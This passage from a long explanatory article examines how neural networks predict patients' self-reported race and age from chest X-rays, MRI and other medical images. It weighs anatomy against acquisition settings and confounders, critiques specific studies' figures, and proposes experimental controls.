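| Stanford | Emory | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Emory | Boston | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Emory | Stanford | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

These scores are very high, and they barely fall at a new hospital, even though the racial mix differs greatly between the three hospitals. Individual labels can still be unreliable. Only about 7% of the Stanford patients with a recorded race were Black, so at the midpoint threshold roughly half of the patients such a network flagged as Black would not be Black.

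For other kinds of image, the team had fewer patients, and the networks only had to tell Black from White. A network trained on chest CT scans from 512 people in a lung-cancer screening trial scored 0.96 on scans from that trial, 0.90 at Stanford and 0.87 at Emory. The Stanford test included only 23 Black patients. Side-view X-rays of the neck gave 0.92. Hand X-rays, from a collection made for judging children's bone age, gave 0.91 in one of the paper's tables and 0.87 in another. Mammograms gave the lowest score, 0.81, although their collection was by far the largest of these, with 27,160 women. The team tested the neck, hand and breast networks only on images from the same source as the training images.

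*Artificial intelligence predicts patients' race from their medical images*, MIT EECS's account of the study, describes the task as one that "even the most seasoned physicians cannot do". The study reports no test of physicians. The best support for the claim comes from Yang and colleagues, whose three radiologists scored near chance.

### Which explanations did the team test?

The team listed factors that differ on average between racial groups in America and might show on an X-ray. They tested some by trying to predict race from the factor alone, without the image. For others, they removed the factor from the images, or compared only patients who were alike in that respect, and checked whether the network could still predict race.

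| Suspected explanation | AUC from the factor alone | AUC from images with the factor removed or held steady |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 | 0.92–0.99 |
| Breast density | 0.54 | – |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 | – |
| Disease labels | 0.61 (Boston), 0.57 (Stanford) | 0.91–0.95 |
| Bone brightness | – | 0.96 (Boston), 0.94 (Stanford) |
| Age | – | 0.85–0.96 |
| Sex | – | 0.91–0.95 |
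| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 | – |

Body mass index predicted race poorly, and the image network worked well among both thin and heavy patients. The team also checked whether Stanford recorded weight more often for one race than another. Whether a patient had a recorded body mass index was nearly useless for predicting race, with a score of 0.52.

For disease, they used the 14 labels attached to each X-ray, which cover conditions such as pneumonia and devices such as pacemakers. They then trained and tested a network only on X-rays labelled as showing no disease, and it did about as well as the network trained on all the X-rays.

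When the team trained a network on a Boston dataset in which disease was equally common in each group, the AUC fell to 0.75, and the article doesn't explain why. This may be because balancing the groups meant discarding most of the images, leaving the network with too little to learn from. It is less likely that disease reveals more about race than the other tests suggest, because scores were also good on disease-free X-rays.

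Bone density was a plausible cue because Black Americans have denser bones on average, and dense bone looks brighter on an X-ray. The team capped the brightness of every image at 60% and trained new networks on the capped images, but the scores hardly changed. They admit that some trace of bone may have survived. Capping brightness also leaves the shape of the skeleton visible, so the test covers only bone density.

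If the network were picking up the accumulated effects of poverty, discrimination and worse healthcare, race should be easier to predict in older patients, who have lived with these conditions longer. Banerjee and colleagues tested this across five age groups and found no such trend. The lowest score, 0.85, was for Asian patients under 20, a group with only 20 test images.

### How much of the image does the network need?

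The team next damaged the Boston X-rays in various ways to find out where the information was.

Any image can be written as a sum of waves. Broad waves carry the large patches of light and dark, and fine waves carry edges and texture. The team deleted some of the waves, rebuilt the images and trained new networks on them. Networks given only the broad waves could still identify race until the image was little more than a blur. Those given only the fine waves could do so even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. In the preprint, the score for separating White patients from everyone else was about 0.91 when the filter removed very little. It was 0.82 when the filter removed nearly the whole middle range, and 0.84 when it kept only a narrow band of fairly fine waves.

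Shrinking the images had a more gradual effect.

| Image size in pixels | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 40 × 40 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 80 × 80 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 160 × 160 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 320 × 320 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A 4 × 4 image is only sixteen grey squares, so it is odd that the network scores above chance on such images. But its score of 0.63 is about the same as the score from patient records, and most of the network's ability depends on images in which a person could make out a chest.

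To test noise and blur, the team gave damaged images to a network trained on clean ones, instead of training a new network. The score fell to between 0.74 and 0.80 with noise and between 0.64 and 0.72 with blur. (A table in the preprint has lower figures for both.) A network can fail on an unfamiliar kind of image even if the information is still there, so these scores are only a minimum for how well a network could tell race from noisy or blurred images.

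A network trained to identify race from whole X-rays scored 0.93 to 0.94 on whole X-rays, 0.85 to 0.87 when the team blanked out the lungs, and 0.68 to 0.74 when they left only the lungs. More of the signal seems to lie outside the lungs than in them, although the lungs-only images also differ most from the training images, which may have lowered the score.

Finally, the team divided each X-ray into a grid of nine squares. Blacking out any one of them made almost no difference. They also trained networks on a single square, enlarged to full size, with these results for White patients against the rest:

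| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Middle row | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom row | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The paper concludes that a network usually does almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. That is fair for the ninths in the top row, but not for those in the other two rows. The top of the image is clearly more useful than the bottom, so the signal isn't spread evenly.

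Together, the damage tests make it very unlikely that the network relies on a single telltale mark. Blacking out one corner, for example, would remove a letter that a technician had placed there. The information is redundant, so the network can lose a large part of it and still predict race from the rest. This also limits what the bone test can show, because a network that does just as well without bright bone may still use it when it is there. And a signal found all over the image need not come from the body, because the way a hospital exposes and processes an X-ray also affects the whole picture.

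### Does a disease model pick up race by itself?

All of these networks were trained on race labels. A hospital would not normally train a model that way, so the team also tested one trained only to find disease.

Banerjee and colleagues trained a network on the Boston X-rays to detect the 14 conditions, then trained a probe to predict race from its frozen features. The probe scored 0.80 for Asian patients, 0.84 for White patients and 0.86 for Black patients. A probe of a second network, trained to recognise individual patients from their X-rays, scored 0.83 to 0.90. They concluded that models are likely to learn cues related to race even without being trained to, and to use those cues in their decisions.

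The probe doesn't support a claim that strong. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, repeated it with the same patient split and added the missing comparisons. The table shows their results for the Stanford X-rays.

| What the frozen network had learned from | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| X-rays of all patients, to find disease | 0.78–0.80 |
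| X-rays of White patients only, to find disease | 0.77–0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77–0.79 |
| Nothing (random parameters) | 0.67–0.75 |

The network trained on everyday photographs had never processed a medical image, yet its features predicted race as well as the disease model's did. The results for the Boston X-rays were similar. The original probe therefore mainly shows that race is easy to recover from an X-ray with almost any general-purpose image features, not that a network learns to detect race by learning to detect disease.

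Disease models have no special tendency to pick up race, but nearly any model that processes chest X-rays will have the information available. Glocker and colleagues stress that having this information doesn't mean a model uses it. Their probes scored about 0.17 lower, on average, than a network trained on race, sex and disease together, so a disease model encodes race much less clearly than a model trained with race labels.

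### Could the explanation be a combination?

The team ruled out several explanations one at a time, but a network could combine small amounts of information about body build, disease and age. When the team combined these factors, the result was only 0.65.

If the scores follow bell curves, an AUC of 0.65 puts the two groups' averages about 0.54 standard deviations apart, and an AUC of 0.98 puts them about 2.9 apart. Reaching 0.98 would take around 28 independent cues, each as informative as all of those patient records put together. A combination of the factors as hospitals record them is therefore not a plausible explanation for the higher AUC.

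But hospitals record these factors crudely. An X-ray shows where fat and muscle lie, which body mass index does not record, and how much fluid surrounds the lungs, which a disease label marks only as present or absent. *RadDiff* (2026), a study that uses AI to describe differences between sets of X-rays, compared images that a classifier had confidently labelled White or Asian. The White set had more implanted ports for giving drugs, more overinflated lungs and more large hernias. These differences show how much clinical detail the 14 labels miss, but not that the classifier relies on that detail, so the study goes too far in concluding that non-biological confounders largely drive race prediction.

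Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023), in *Not So Black and White*, tested age and sex more directly. They took a network trained on Stanford X-rays to separate White patients from everyone else, and tested it on Boston patients while changing the mix of men and women. The AUC fell from about 0.93 to 0.87 as they moved towards a test set in which every White patient was a woman and every other patient a man. Doing the same with age lowered it to 0.85. The paper suggests that characteristics other than race may be the main basis for race prediction, but its results suggest that sex and age contribute something and leave most of the signal unexplained. Women are a larger share of Black and Asian patients than of White ones in the Stanford data, so a network that relied on sex would have got the final test set badly wrong, whereas this one still scored 0.87.

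Networks predict race less accurately from heart ultrasound than from chest X-rays. The published version of *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2022) describes a network trained on 99,909 Stanford videos. It scored 0.71 to 0.74 for race at Stanford and 0.63 to 0.71 at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, compared with 0.93 and 0.85 for sex. Using only a list of each patient's illnesses to separate White from non-White patients gave 0.62. A combination of ordinary factors could plausibly account for nearly all of the network's ability to predict race from these videos. Low resolution is probably not the reason for the lower scores, because the videos were 112 × 112 pixels and chest X-rays of only 80 × 80 gave 0.90 or more.

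An earlier study of chest X-rays by Jabbour and colleagues also got a low score for race, only 0.66 (margin of error 0.54 to 0.79), on 1,296 patients from one institution. Gichoya and colleagues attributed the lower score to how that network was trained, but could not check because they had no access to the images.

### Does it work outside the United States?

All the hospitals in the main study are American, and the three that supplied the chest X-rays are academic centres. A network that works in Atlanta after training in Boston is not relying on a quirk of one Boston hospital, but it could be relying on something American hospitals share, such as which patients they X-ray lying in bed, or on illnesses that follow from how Black and White Americans live. Gichoya and colleagues note that Boston and Stanford imaged all their patients in the same places and by the same processes, "presumably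 independently of race", but they did not test this.

Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2024) replicated the finding in Britain with a different kind of scan. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* used heart MRI scans of 218 Black and 218 White volunteers from UK Biobank, matched for age and sex. The network identified race correctly 95.9% of the time, and 91.3% of the time when the heart was blurred out. When the image was cropped to the heart alone, accuracy fell to 55.4%, little better than chance.

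So the network was mostly using what surrounds the heart. Maps of what it relied on highlighted other parts of the body, such as the fat under the skin, in 42% of images, and flaws produced by the scanner in 50%. The Black volunteers were somewhat heavier on average, and the team had not matched for weight. The result also fits the weak scores from ultrasound, which shows little besides the heart. But the heart may be somewhat more informative than 55.4% implies. A network given only the outlines that experts had drawn around the heart's chambers was right 74.2% of the time, perhaps because the outlines preserved the heart's size and its position in the frame.

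Evidence from other scans is more limited. *An Investigation into Race Bias in Random Forest Models* reports 60–70% accuracy in telling Black from White women using standard measurements from breast MRI. *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI* (2026) describes its race results as unreliable because one of its datasets included only 84 Black participants.

The British study trained a new network on British scans. *Lost in Translation* (Bachina, Garin and colleagues, 2026) instead trained networks on American chest X-rays and tested whether they worked abroad, using seven collections from Brazil, China, India, Japan, Spain and Vietnam. It also added a Hispanic/Latino category, which the main study had left out. On American X-rays the race networks scored above 0.82, compared with at least 0.91 in the main study. The extra category may partly explain the difference.

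The networks for sex and age mostly performed well on images from abroad, scoring above 0.90 for sex and 0.80 for age on most of the collections. The race networks performed poorly. According to census figures, over 99% of people in China, India, Japan and Vietnam would count as Asian in American terms, but the networks predicted a far smaller share.

This is the best evidence so far that the networks have not learned a universal bodily sign of race, but it has a serious weakness. The foreign collections had no race labels, so Bachina and colleagues could only compare the share of patients given each label with the national census. A network trained in Boston, where fewer than 4% of patients were Asian, may rarely choose that label anywhere, even if it ranks patients well by how likely they are to be Asian. The chest CT probe that missed most of the Black patients despite a good AUC failed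 in this way. Predictions of sex are much less affected, because men and women are both common everywhere. "Asian" also covers very different populations, and the Asian patients at an American hospital may not resemble those in Hanoi or Delhi.

A fairer test would report an AUC for X-rays from patients abroad who had stated their own race. The patients would need to come from a country where more than one of the American categories is common, which excludes Japan and Vietnam. Brazil would be a better choice, since 43.5% of its people fall under the American category "White".

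## What in the image gives race away?

The race networks worked on images from American hospitals that were not in their training data, but they labelled far too few people in Asia as Asian. They might be detecting something about patients' bodies or about how American hospitals take images. The four main explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is the main one |
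|---|---|
| Anatomy: the shape and size of bones, organs, fat and muscle | Race stays predictable on any machine and with any settings, and the outlines of the body are enough |
| Tissue density or pigment | The amounts of light and dark in the image are enough, without any shapes |
| Disease and living conditions | Prediction gets worse among healthy people, and among groups who live alike |
| Acquisition: machine, view, exposure, field of view, contrast settings | Prediction fails once everyone is imaged in the same way, and one person imaged in two ways gets two different scores |

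Gichoya and colleagues' tests with body mass index, disease labels and bone brightness count against simple versions of the first three explanations. They tested the effect of how the images were acquired much less thoroughly.

The explanations also overlap. A thick chest needs more radiation than a thin one, so the exposure setting partly reflects the patient's body. A very sick patient is more likely to have an X-ray in bed, so the view partly reflects disease. Diet, work and illness all change the body, so anatomical differences aren't necessarily inborn.

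### How the way a picture is taken can point to race

For a frontal chest X-ray, a patient who can stand faces the detector, and the beam enters through the back. If the patient can't stand, staff usually bring a portable machine to the bed and send the beam through the front, which puts the heart further from the detector and makes it look bigger. According to *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (2026), 60.5% of the frontal images in the Boston collection are portable, because so many of its patients came from intensive care and the emergency department. If one racial group arrives sicker, or more often through the emergency department, the direction of the beam will carry some information about race.

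William Lotter (2024) made the main case that the way an X-ray is acquired helps reveal race. His paper, *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest X-rays*, examined view, field of view and contrast settings in two X-ray collections. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite it for the finding that settings such as the view are major contributors to race prediction.

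View can't be the whole explanation, though. If a share *p* of one group and a share *q* of the other have portable X-rays, a program that knows only the view gets

AUC = 0.5 + (p − q)/2

If 70% of one group's images and 50% of the other's used a given view, which would be a large difference, the view alone would give an AUC of 0.60. To reach the race networks' 0.98, the shares would have to differ by 96 percentage points. By the bell-curve arithmetic used earlier, it would otherwise take more than 60 independent cues with an AUC of 0.60 each. Contrast and field of view vary by degrees, so they could be more informative than a yes-or-no fact like the view, but they would have to be far more informative to reach 0.98.

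Experiments that change a setting, such as contrast, and measure the effect on the race score are also easy to overinterpret. Almost any network's output shifts when the contrast of its input changes, so a shift shows that the network is sensitive to contrast, but not how much of its success came from contrast differences between Black and White patients.

Lotter's practical result may matter more than the explanation. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Lotter narrowed a gap in underdiagnosis between racial groups by choosing a separate decision threshold for each view. To see why this can work, suppose that a model with one threshold misses 10% of sick patients on portable X-rays and 30% on standing ones.

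| | Sick patients with portable X-rays | Missed with one threshold | Missed with a threshold for each view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70% | 16% | 20% |
| Group B | 30% | 24% | 20% |

In the last column, the hospital has set both thresholds so that the model misses 20% of sick patients on either view. The gap of 8 percentage points disappears, although neither the model nor the hospital used anybody's race. (It isn't free: the model now misses more patients in group A, and it will raise more false alarms on standing X-rays.)

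The model in the example never detected race. It performed worse on one view, and one group had more images taken from that view. So if separate thresholds shrink a real gap, image acquisition explains part of the gap, but the networks that predict race could still be getting most of their information from the body.

### Can a network tell race from grey levels alone?

*Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023) describes models trained only on how often each shade of grey appears in an X-ray. Each pixel had a brightness between 0 and 255. The team counted the pixels at each value, dropped the count for zero, and converted the rest to percentages so that image size wouldn't matter. The resulting list of 255 numbers doesn't show the ribs, lungs or heart. The team made these lists for 298,827 frontal X-rays from Indiana,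 Emory, Minnesota and the Boston collection, and trained small neural networks and decision trees on them.

The table gives the AUC of the best decision-tree model in each place.

| X-rays from | Black or White | Black or anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Indiana | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Emory | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Minnesota | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Boston | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| All except Boston | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| All together | 0.70 | 0.77 |

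The abstract's main result, the 0.77, is doubtful. It is higher than the score at any single hospital system, and it appears only when the Boston images are pooled with the rest, even though Boston has the lowest score. About 18% of the Boston images show Black patients, compared with about 40% of the others. A program that detected only whether an image came from Boston, and nothing about the patient, would therefore get an AUC of 0.63.

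The 0.77 may even be a mistake. The paper lists an accuracy of 68.5% and an AUC of 77.2% for the decision trees. Always answering "not Black" would be right about 75% of the time, so a sensible model's accuracy should not be as low as 68.5%. On the same images, the team's neural network had nearly the reverse figures, an accuracy of 77.0% and an AUC of 68.4%. If somebody swapped the two figures for the decision trees, that would explain both the low accuracy and the near reversal.

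The scores within one hospital system are more reliable, and they range from about 0.60 to 0.74. So the greys carry some information about race, but much less than the whole image. Weight alone doesn't explain the signal, because at Emory the decision trees scored between 0.65 and 0.67 in each of four weight groups, from underweight to obese. The neural network also scored 0.69 for telling Black from White patients in a very uniform set of 5,718 X-rays, all of male inpatients aged 60 to 80, taken on one model of machine at a fixed voltage and within a narrow range of exposure.

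Some of the other scores are erratic. When voltage and exposure were both restricted, the network trained to tell Black patients from everyone else scored 0.40, which is worse than guessing. The team trained and tested each network only once, so small differences between these scores mean little.

The signal in the greys could come from the body or the machine. A large heart adds light pixels and large lungs add dark ones, wherever they are in the picture, so the greys still carry information about the body after the shapes are removed. The same lists of greys predicted sex at Emory with an AUC of 0.75, and sex certainly changes the chest. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that body build remains in their data, but their abstract contrasts greys with "physical structure", which makes the result sound like evidence for acquisition.

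On average, Black patients' X-rays had more pixels in the dark range that covers background, skin, muscle and parts of the lung, and fewer in a bright range that includes bone. One might expect the reverse if denser bones were the cue. But the team scaled many of the images by their brightest pixel, so a very bright spot, such as dense bone or a metal marker, would darken the rest of the picture, and the averages therefore can't show whether bone density is the cue.

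Skin colour is an unlikely cue on an X-ray. Melanin, the pigment in skin, is made of light elements like the tissue around it and lies in a very thin layer, so it should hardly affect the beam. Retinal photographs, by contrast, record visible light, so the pigment at the back of the eye changes their colour. Coyner and colleagues removed the colour from photographs of infants' eyes, kept only maps of the blood vessels, and could still predict race, so colour can't be the only cue in those images. But the maps may not show anatomy alone, because the software that traces the vessels might trace them differently where a darker background gives less contrast.

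### What is left when the settings are the same?

Burns and colleagues describe their most useful experiment in only a few lines. They trained ordinary image networks on whole X-rays from Emory, all taken with one model of machine, the Carestream DRX-Revolution. Staff wheel this mobile unit to the bedside, so nearly all the images were probably portable views. The networks scored 0.99 for race, and they scored the same when the team kept only images taken at one voltage and again when it also restricted the exposure.

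If the machine, view or voltage were the main cue, these scores should have dropped sharply, but they didn't drop at all. The voltage test was meaningful because it excluded nearly two-thirds of the images. The exposure test excluded too few to be meaningful, since the permitted range covered more than 97% of the images, according to the paper's results.

The way the images were acquired could still reveal race. Emory has many machines of the same model, and if some serve mostly Black neighbourhoods, a network could learn the quirks of individual machines. Those quirks wouldn't help it in Boston or Stanford, however, where Gichoya and colleagues' Emory network did nearly as well as it did at Emory. The team also didn't hold fixed the field of view, the patient's position or the ward. To explain the results, a difference of this kind would have to correlate closely with race in hospitals thousands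 of miles apart. That's possible, but the body seems a likelier source for most of the signal.

Models trained to find disease may be a different case. Sutariya and Petersen followed Lotter in using only frontal X-rays, and kept one image per patient. They trained a disease model, then trained a probe to predict race from its frozen features. The probe scored 0.64 on Boston images and 0.62 on Stanford images, well below the 0.80 to 0.86 that Banerjee and colleagues got from their disease model. Cropping the Boston images to the lungs made no difference. The choice of view could explain the drop, but the new study also had fewer images, added Hispanic patients as a fourth group, and randomly rotated and flipped its training images, any of which could have lowered the score.

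Brain scans give the most direct comparison of anatomy with acquisition. An MRI scanner can produce very different pictures of the same brain, depending on the timing of its radio pulses. *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI* used software to split each scan into an image that keeps the brain's structure and evens out the contrast, and a list of 512 numbers that describes the contrast and keeps as little of the structure as possible. The study then trained separate networks on the full scans, the anatomy images and the contrast numbers.

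The scans came from three collections: OASIS and ADNI, both of older adults, and HCP, of adults in their twenties and thirties. Networks trained on all three together distinguished Black from White participants with a balanced accuracy of 0.91 from the full scan, 0.93 from the anatomy and 0.68 from the contrast. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares classified correctly in each group, so guessing gives 0.5.) The gap between anatomy and contrast was larger when a network was tested on a collection it hadn't been trained on.

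| Trained on | Tested on | Full scan | Anatomy | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS | HCP | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| OASIS | ADNI | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| HCP | OASIS | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| HCP | ADNI | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| ADNI | OASIS | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| ADNI | HCP | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The anatomy networks worked on every collection, but the contrast networks mostly did no better than chance on collections other than their own, as one would expect if each had learned which scanner or protocol went with which group in its own collection.

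The separation of anatomy from contrast is incomplete. From the anatomy images, a probe could pick the right scanner and protocol out of 15 groups 42.5% of the time, compared with 6.7% for guessing. The contrast numbers predicted the volume inside the skull with an R² of 0.81. The scanner settings alone, without any image, predicted that volume with an R² of 0.74. The researchers attribute this to different scanners having served different kinds of people. Technicians may also have adjusted some settings to head size, in which case acquisition and anatomy can't be fully separated even in principle.

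The contrast networks were also smaller than the others, which may have lowered their scores. The exact figures for race are unreliable wherever ADNI is involved, because so few of its participants are Black. On ADNI, the anatomy network trained on OASIS scored 0.99, while one trained on ADNI itself scored 0.82, and a gap in that direction is hard to explain except by chance. But the pattern also holds between OASIS and HCP, which each had about 170 Black participants.

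This evidence comes from brain scans, so it doesn't prove that the signal for race in chest X-rays is anatomical. The source of the signal may also vary. In UK Biobank's heart scans, the network's heat maps highlighted scanner flaws in half the images, even though the project scans everyone by a standard procedure. Lee and colleagues suggest that small changes to that procedure over the years may have changed the flaws. For that to help a network predict race, the racial mix of volunteers would have to have changed over the same years.

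### Can an AI system describe the difference?

*RadDiff*, the AI system that compared X-rays classed as White with X-rays classed as Asian, searches for differences in repeated rounds. It draws 20 images from each set, and one model captions them in the style of a radiology report. A language model uses the captions and images to suggest possible differences between the two sets. Another model then scores how well each suggestion fits all the images, and the best suggestions go into the next round, with close-ups of the relevant areas.

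Its developers took the ports, hernias and overinflated lungs in the White set as a sign of confounding, and cited Lotter's work on image acquisition in support. For the Asian set, seven of the top ten descriptions were about how normal the X-rays looked.

There are several reasons to give this little weight as proof.

The system is often wrong. When its developers tested it on 57 pairs of image sets with known differences, its top suggestion was right 47% of the time, and 23% of the time on the hard pairs. An earlier general-purpose system was right 2% of the time, so this is still a big advance. A difference that radiologists can't see is presumably harder to identify than any in the test.

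The system can also find only differences that can be described in the vocabulary of its captions, which comes from radiology reports and covers tubes, fluid and heart size. A faint shift in contrast or a slight difference in rib shape would probably never come up. If the race network depends on something nobody has a name for, the system will list other, convincing-sounding differences instead.

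What it did find is mostly not acquisition, because neither a port nor a hernia depends on how the hospital takes the picture.

Age might also explain some of the list. The developers balanced age or sex in their other comparisons, but they describe the X-rays behind the race comparison as unstratified. When they compared older with younger COVID-19 patients, the system listed overinflated lungs and flattened diaphragms for the older group, which is almost the same description it gave for the White group. In the Boston collection, White patients are about four years older than Asian patients on average, based on figures in Burns and colleagues' paper.

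The list is better treated as a set of hypotheses, like the 14 that Delavari and colleagues took from their retinal network. One could, for instance, digitally remove the ports from the White patients' X-rays and check whether the race score changes. If it doesn't, the ports are a real difference between the two sets, but the network doesn't use them.

### Why knee X-rays seem to show who drinks beer

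Researchers at Dartmouth Health, a hospital group in New Hampshire, trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether a patient avoided beer and whether a patient avoided refried beans. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of joint disease. Although nobody thinks that refried beans leave a mark on the knee, the networks made both predictions with an accuracy that Dartmouth Health's account of the study, *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, describes as surprising.

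A network can get such a result by recognising where the X-ray was taken. Suppose a study has two clinics of equal size, and 30% of patients at one and 60% at the other avoid refried beans, because tastes differ between regions. The clinics use different X-ray machines. A network that learns to recognise only the machine will get an AUC of 0.65 for predicting who avoids beans. The Dartmouth team found that the networks picked up on equipment and on the markers that clinics place in the image, and that a network could learn to predict the year of the X-ray.

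A network could also predict beer drinking by detecting sex, just as the retinal network in Qatar predicted testosterone, because men on average drink more beer than women and have bigger knees. The headline is right that the X-rays don't show beer drinking, in that beer hasn't changed the knee. But the network would be using real anatomy, and its prediction could still be better than guessing for any patient whose sex is visible.

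The team tried to remove the shortcuts, with little success. When they blocked one, the networks learned another they had not used before. Brandon Hill, one of the researchers, called this "pernicious". As the bone-brightness test for race already suggested, this also weakens studies that rule out explanations one at a time, because a network can switch to another cue each time and a researcher could wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

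So a high score shows that the image and the label are correlated in that dataset, but not why. This applies to every attribute predicted from medical images, including plausible ones. A network that predicts diabetes from a knee X-ray might do so in the same way as for beans, but readers will tend to accept that diabetes affects the knee because it sounds reasonable.

The evidence that networks can detect race is still stronger than the evidence that they can detect whether someone eats beans, because the chest X-ray networks also worked on images from hospitals that weren't in their training data. The knee study gives more reason to doubt results tested only on images from one source, such as predictions of race from hand X-rays and mammograms.

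It also suggests an easy check. Before claiming that an image reveals some attribute, researchers could train the same network on the same images to predict something the images shouldn't reveal, such as whether a person eats refried beans. If the network scores 0.65 on that, a score of 0.68 on a serious attribute isn't impressive.

### What would separate anatomy from acquisition?

The cleanest test would image every person in two ways. A team would recruit volunteers of each race and scan all of them on two machines, or with two sets of contrast settings, in random order. It would then run an existing race network on all the scans and see whether the scores follow the person or the settings. In the simplest case, the score is a sum:

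score = person + settings + noise

If the network relies on anatomy, each person's two scores will be close together, and the racial groups' average scores will be far apart under either setting. If it relies on acquisition settings, each person's two scores will differ by about as much as the group averages normally do, and those averages will be nearly equal when everyone is imaged with the same settings.

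That tests an already trained network. To find out how much information about race the body itself contains, the team would have to train a new network on images taken with settings assigned at random to each person. Race and settings would then be unrelated by design, so learning about the settings would not help the network predict race. Its AUC on new people, also imaged with random settings, would measure what comes from the body. Matching patients after the fact is weaker because it only accounts for recorded settings.

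For MRI this is practical, since a second scan involves no radiation. For X-rays it would mean exposing healthy people to radiation for no medical benefit, but hospitals already have similar data. The Boston collection has nearly four frontal X-rays per patient on average, and some patients must have had a portable X-ray in bed and a standing one a few days later. Comparing the race scores within those pairs would show how much the view matters in the same patient. The patient's illness might have changed in between, but this is a smaller problem if the X-rays were taken close together. A plastic model of a chest, like those hospitals use to check their machines, would also help. If its race score changed from one hospital to the next, the cause could only be the machine or the settings.

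Controls that take less work can at least catch the worst errors. Na and Ahn (2026), in *Deep Learning for Schatzker Classification on Anteroposterior Radiographs*, applied four of them to a network that classifies fractures of the upper shinbone, to separate the information it gets from the fracture, the surrounding anatomy, the annotations and the way the archive was assembled. They had only 421 X-rays from 186 patients, so such controls are feasible even with a small dataset.

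Even if race scores did follow the person, the cause would still be unclear. Anatomical differences between American racial groups could come from ancestry, or from diet, work, air quality and medical care, and researchers could not tell which from the image alone. To separate these causes, they would need to use the same settings to image people of similar ancestry who have lived in very different conditions, such as West Africans in Accra and their relatives in Atlanta.

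## What else do medical scans reveal about age, body and circumstances?

It is easier to explain how machines infer age from a chest X-ray than how they infer race, because radiologists can see some of the changes that come with age. For example, calcium builds up in the aortic arch, the bend in the large artery above the heart. Heat maps for networks that estimate age usually highlight the same area.

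Mitsuyama, Matsumoto and colleagues (2023), in *Chest radiography as a biomarker of ageing*, trained a network to estimate age from chest X-rays taken at health check-ups at two Japanese institutions, using only people with no recorded disease. Its average error was about 2.5 years on new people from those institutions and 3.0 years at a third hospital, so it lost little accuracy on outside data. For people over 80 at the third hospital the error was 7.9 years, probably because few people reach that age without a recorded disease, which left the network few examples to learn from. *Using Deep Neural Networks for Predicting Age and Sex* reports an error of 2.1 years, and an AUC above 0.99 for sex, in healthy adults with an average age of 39. But Mitsuyama and colleagues found no earlier study of this kind that used data from several institutions, so its test images probably came from the same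 source as its training images.

### An X-ray age that predicts death

In *Deep Learning to Estimate Biological Age From Chest Radiographs*, Raghu, Weiss and colleagues (2021) built a model, CXR-Age, to produce a number that reflects how long people are likely to live. They first trained it to estimate calendar age from more than 100,000 X-rays. They then retrained it to predict who would die, using a quarter of the X-rays from PLCO, an American cancer-screening trial, so its output is a risk score expressed as an age in years.

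The researchers tested the CXR-Age model on the other 40,967 people in PLCO, then on 5,414 people from a second trial, NLST. In PLCO, people whose CXR-Age was five years higher died at 2.26 times the rate, while people whose calendar age was five years higher died at 1.77 times the rate. In NLST the ratios were 1.82 and 1.49, according to Mass General's *Artificial Intelligence Estimates Biological Age, Predicts Mortality From a Chest X-ray*.

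These ratios may make the model look better than it is. If its estimates are clustered too close to the average, five years on its scale correspond to more than five calendar years. A scale 30% narrower than calendar age would turn a ratio of 1.77 into 2.26 without adding any information, because 1.77^(1/0.7) ≈ 2.26. In both trials, CXR-Age also helped when the researchers already knew a person's calendar age, risk factors and X-ray findings, which is a better test.

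A Korean team then tested the model on symptom-free adults aged 50 to 80 in *External Testing of a Deep Learning Model to Estimate Biologic Age* (2024). It again had prognostic value, according to AuntMinnie's *CXR-Age algorithm validated in large cohort of Asian individuals*. In *Deep learning chest X-ray age, epigenetic aging clocks* (2025), a study of 2,097 American adults, a higher CXR-Age was associated with more calcium in the heart's arteries, worse lung function and greater frailty. Horvath Age, an established estimate of age from chemical marks on DNA, was not associated with any of these.

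### Brain scans and unfamiliar scanners

Neural networks can also estimate age from brain MRI scans. The model in *Increased Brain-Age Gap in Young Adults With Psychotic Experiences* had an average error of 3.7 years on people held out of its training data and a slightly higher 4.3 years on an outside dataset.

Other models do much worse. *Longitudinal brain-age predictions comprising long-duration spaceflight missions*, a study of astronauts and cosmonauts, tested three published models on new scans, and all three had larger errors than their developers had reported. One model's average error rose from 2.67 to 11.1 years. Its estimates barely changed between repeat scans of the same person, but they were far too high, and the researchers dropped it.

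Differences between scanners are a likely cause of such failures. *Bias and generalizability of brain age prediction models* cites recent work in which the scanning site heavily biased the predictions. Anyone who used the third model on a single patient would have concluded that the patient's brain was ageing alarmingly fast.

### Why the age gap needs correcting

Brain and chest scans produce the same misleading age gaps (estimated minus calendar age) as retinal photographs, because a network that is unsure shades its estimates towards the average. How far it should do so depends on how noisy its reading of a person's age is:

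predicted age = average + s × (reading − average)

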